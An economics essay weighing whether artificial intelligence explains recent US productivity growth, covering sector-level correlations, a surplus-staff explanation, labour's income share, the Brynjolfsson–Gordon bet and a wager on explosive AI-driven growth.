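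Comparing industries is a better test. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its own productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared the change in this contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of firms in the sector that had adopted AI by 2025. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

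Productivity improved more in sectors that had adopted more AI, but with so few sectors the pattern could be due to chance. Retail doesn't fit the pattern, since its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is "living dangerously", and he is right to be wary, because retail was central to the IT boom of the 1990s and can't be dismissed as an oddity. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether AI caused the gains or whether sectors that were already improving were also quick to adopt it.

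Luck tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated up to 2024, the last year with detailed data. By contrast, Stiroh found that productivity gains in the 1990s were significantly larger in the industries that used IT most.

Luck's explanation is that firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. When they later let the surplus workers go or stopped hiring, output per hour rose without any new technology. He finds that growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, even when he accounts for AI exposure.

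He also compares output growth, which rose from a norm of 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent in 1995–2000, while hours worked were rising too. In the recent period, output has grown at about its earlier pace while growth in hours has slowed, which reminds him of the recovery after the 2009 recession. He overstates the slowdown when he writes that hours are falling. According to the November release, they were flat in 2024 and rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025. But the contrast with the 1990s holds, because output has grown by only 2.7 per cent a year since the end of 2019.

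Luck shows that the surplus-staff explanation predicts which industries had a slowdown in hours, but not that it predicts where productivity rose. A slowdown in hours raises productivity only if the missing workers would have added little, and an ageing population or lower immigration could slow hours without raising productivity. Any effect should also be temporary, because firms can shed surplus staff only once. Productivity growth over four quarters has fallen from 3.5 per cent in the middle of 2024 to 2.1 per cent, which is consistent with a fading effect, though the coming revision may reverse part of that fall. If productivity is still growing by more than 2 per cent a year in 2028, it will be hard to attribute that growth to firms shedding workers they hired or kept in 2021.

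Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, infers a large contribution from AI in the information and communication industries. He accepts that earlier job cuts there corrected overhiring, but the cuts continued in 2025 while output boomed. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, was unconvinced and adapted Solow's remark to say that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Brown's case is plausible for programmers, because AI already does much of their work. But information and communication companies also sell to the companies that are building AI, so their output would have risen anyway.

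A rising share of income for capital, and a falling share for labour, would be a sign that machines are replacing people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Although this seems to support forecasts of a growth explosion, the latest drop has a more ordinary explanation. In the second quarter, the prices of what businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7 per cent while hourly pay rose at 4 per cent, and that alone would push labour's share down sharply.

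### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. According to McAfee, Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and to speed up discovery, though perhaps after an initial dip.

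With growth of 2.2 per cent a year for the first six and three quarter years, Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The rate that Gordon now needs follows from simple arithmetic, ignoring compounding:

1. Ten years at 1.8 per cent add up to 18 per cent.
2. Growth so far comes to about 14.9 per cent (6.75 times 2.2).
3. That leaves 3.1 per cent for the remaining three and a quarter years, or about 1 per cent a year.

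Gordon wins if growth averages less than that. If growth returns to the 1.5 per cent of the last business cycle, the average for the decade will be nearly 2 per cent and Brynjolfsson will win comfortably. He would narrowly win even with the 1.1 per cent that Gordon quoted for the 2010s.

Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 per cent chance of winning. That looks low given the arithmetic, but Gordon could plausibly win if growth were very weak for three years, as it was in the first half of the 2010s, or if statisticians revised past growth down. If they lowered the average so far to 2.0 per cent, its level in the January release, Gordon would need growth below 1.4 per cent for the rest of the decade, which is close to the US rate before the pandemic.

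A win for Brynjolfsson would refute Gordon's expectation that productivity growth would stay slow in the 2020s. It wouldn't show that AI was the reason, because the bet depends only on the growth rate. Growth from released staff, new businesses or a surge in ordinary investment counts just as much. The 1.8 per cent threshold is also below the average since 1947, so Brynjolfsson can win without anything unusual happening. Similarly, a win for Gordon caused by a deep recession in 2028 would be little evidence about AI.

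A bet on the cause would need different terms. It might compare TFP from 2026 onward in the industries that use AI most, chosen in advance, with TFP in the rest. Economists could still disagree about the result, but their disagreement would be about the role of AI.

### AI in the official projection, and the distance from an explosion

In February 2026, before the cause of the recent productivity growth was clear, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added an allowance for AI to its productivity projections for the first time, according to CSIS. The CBO estimates that even a difference of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the total federal deficit over ten years by roughly $300 billion.

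Luck calculates that if the part of the recent acceleration that came from slower growth in hours worked reversed completely, the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more than forecast over a decade. At the CBO's ratio, that corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points of annual growth, the whole difference between the last business cycle and this one. The figure is best read as an upper limit, because the CBO's forecast would be that far off only if it assumed that all of the acceleration would last. His general warning is sound, since in 2001 the CBO had recently more than doubled its projection after a few good years, and the growth did not last.

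An allowance for AI is reasonable in a budget forecast, which has to use some number, but the productivity growth rates in dispute differ by only about 1 percentage point. Syverson calculates that if productivity growth stays at 2.2 per cent a year instead of 1.5, GDP per person will be 7 per cent higher after ten years. He calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented, since productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year in 1995–2004. He says past general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. Nobody has yet observed a whole economy make the gain of 5 to 10 points that some AI enthusiasts predict.

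Growth of 30 per cent a year is much further away. If hours worked keep rising by 0.4 per cent a year, as they have since 2019, output per hour would have to grow by more than 29 per cent a year, about 13 times as fast as now. GDP growth in the latest quarter was 4.3 per cent, the fastest in three years but about a seventh of the rate required.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by 15 per cent in any year up to the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not be enough. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will happen, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those stakes, their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20 per cent. The productivity figures so far show no sign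 of such growth, but someone who expects it only once machines can do nearly all work would not expect to see it yet.
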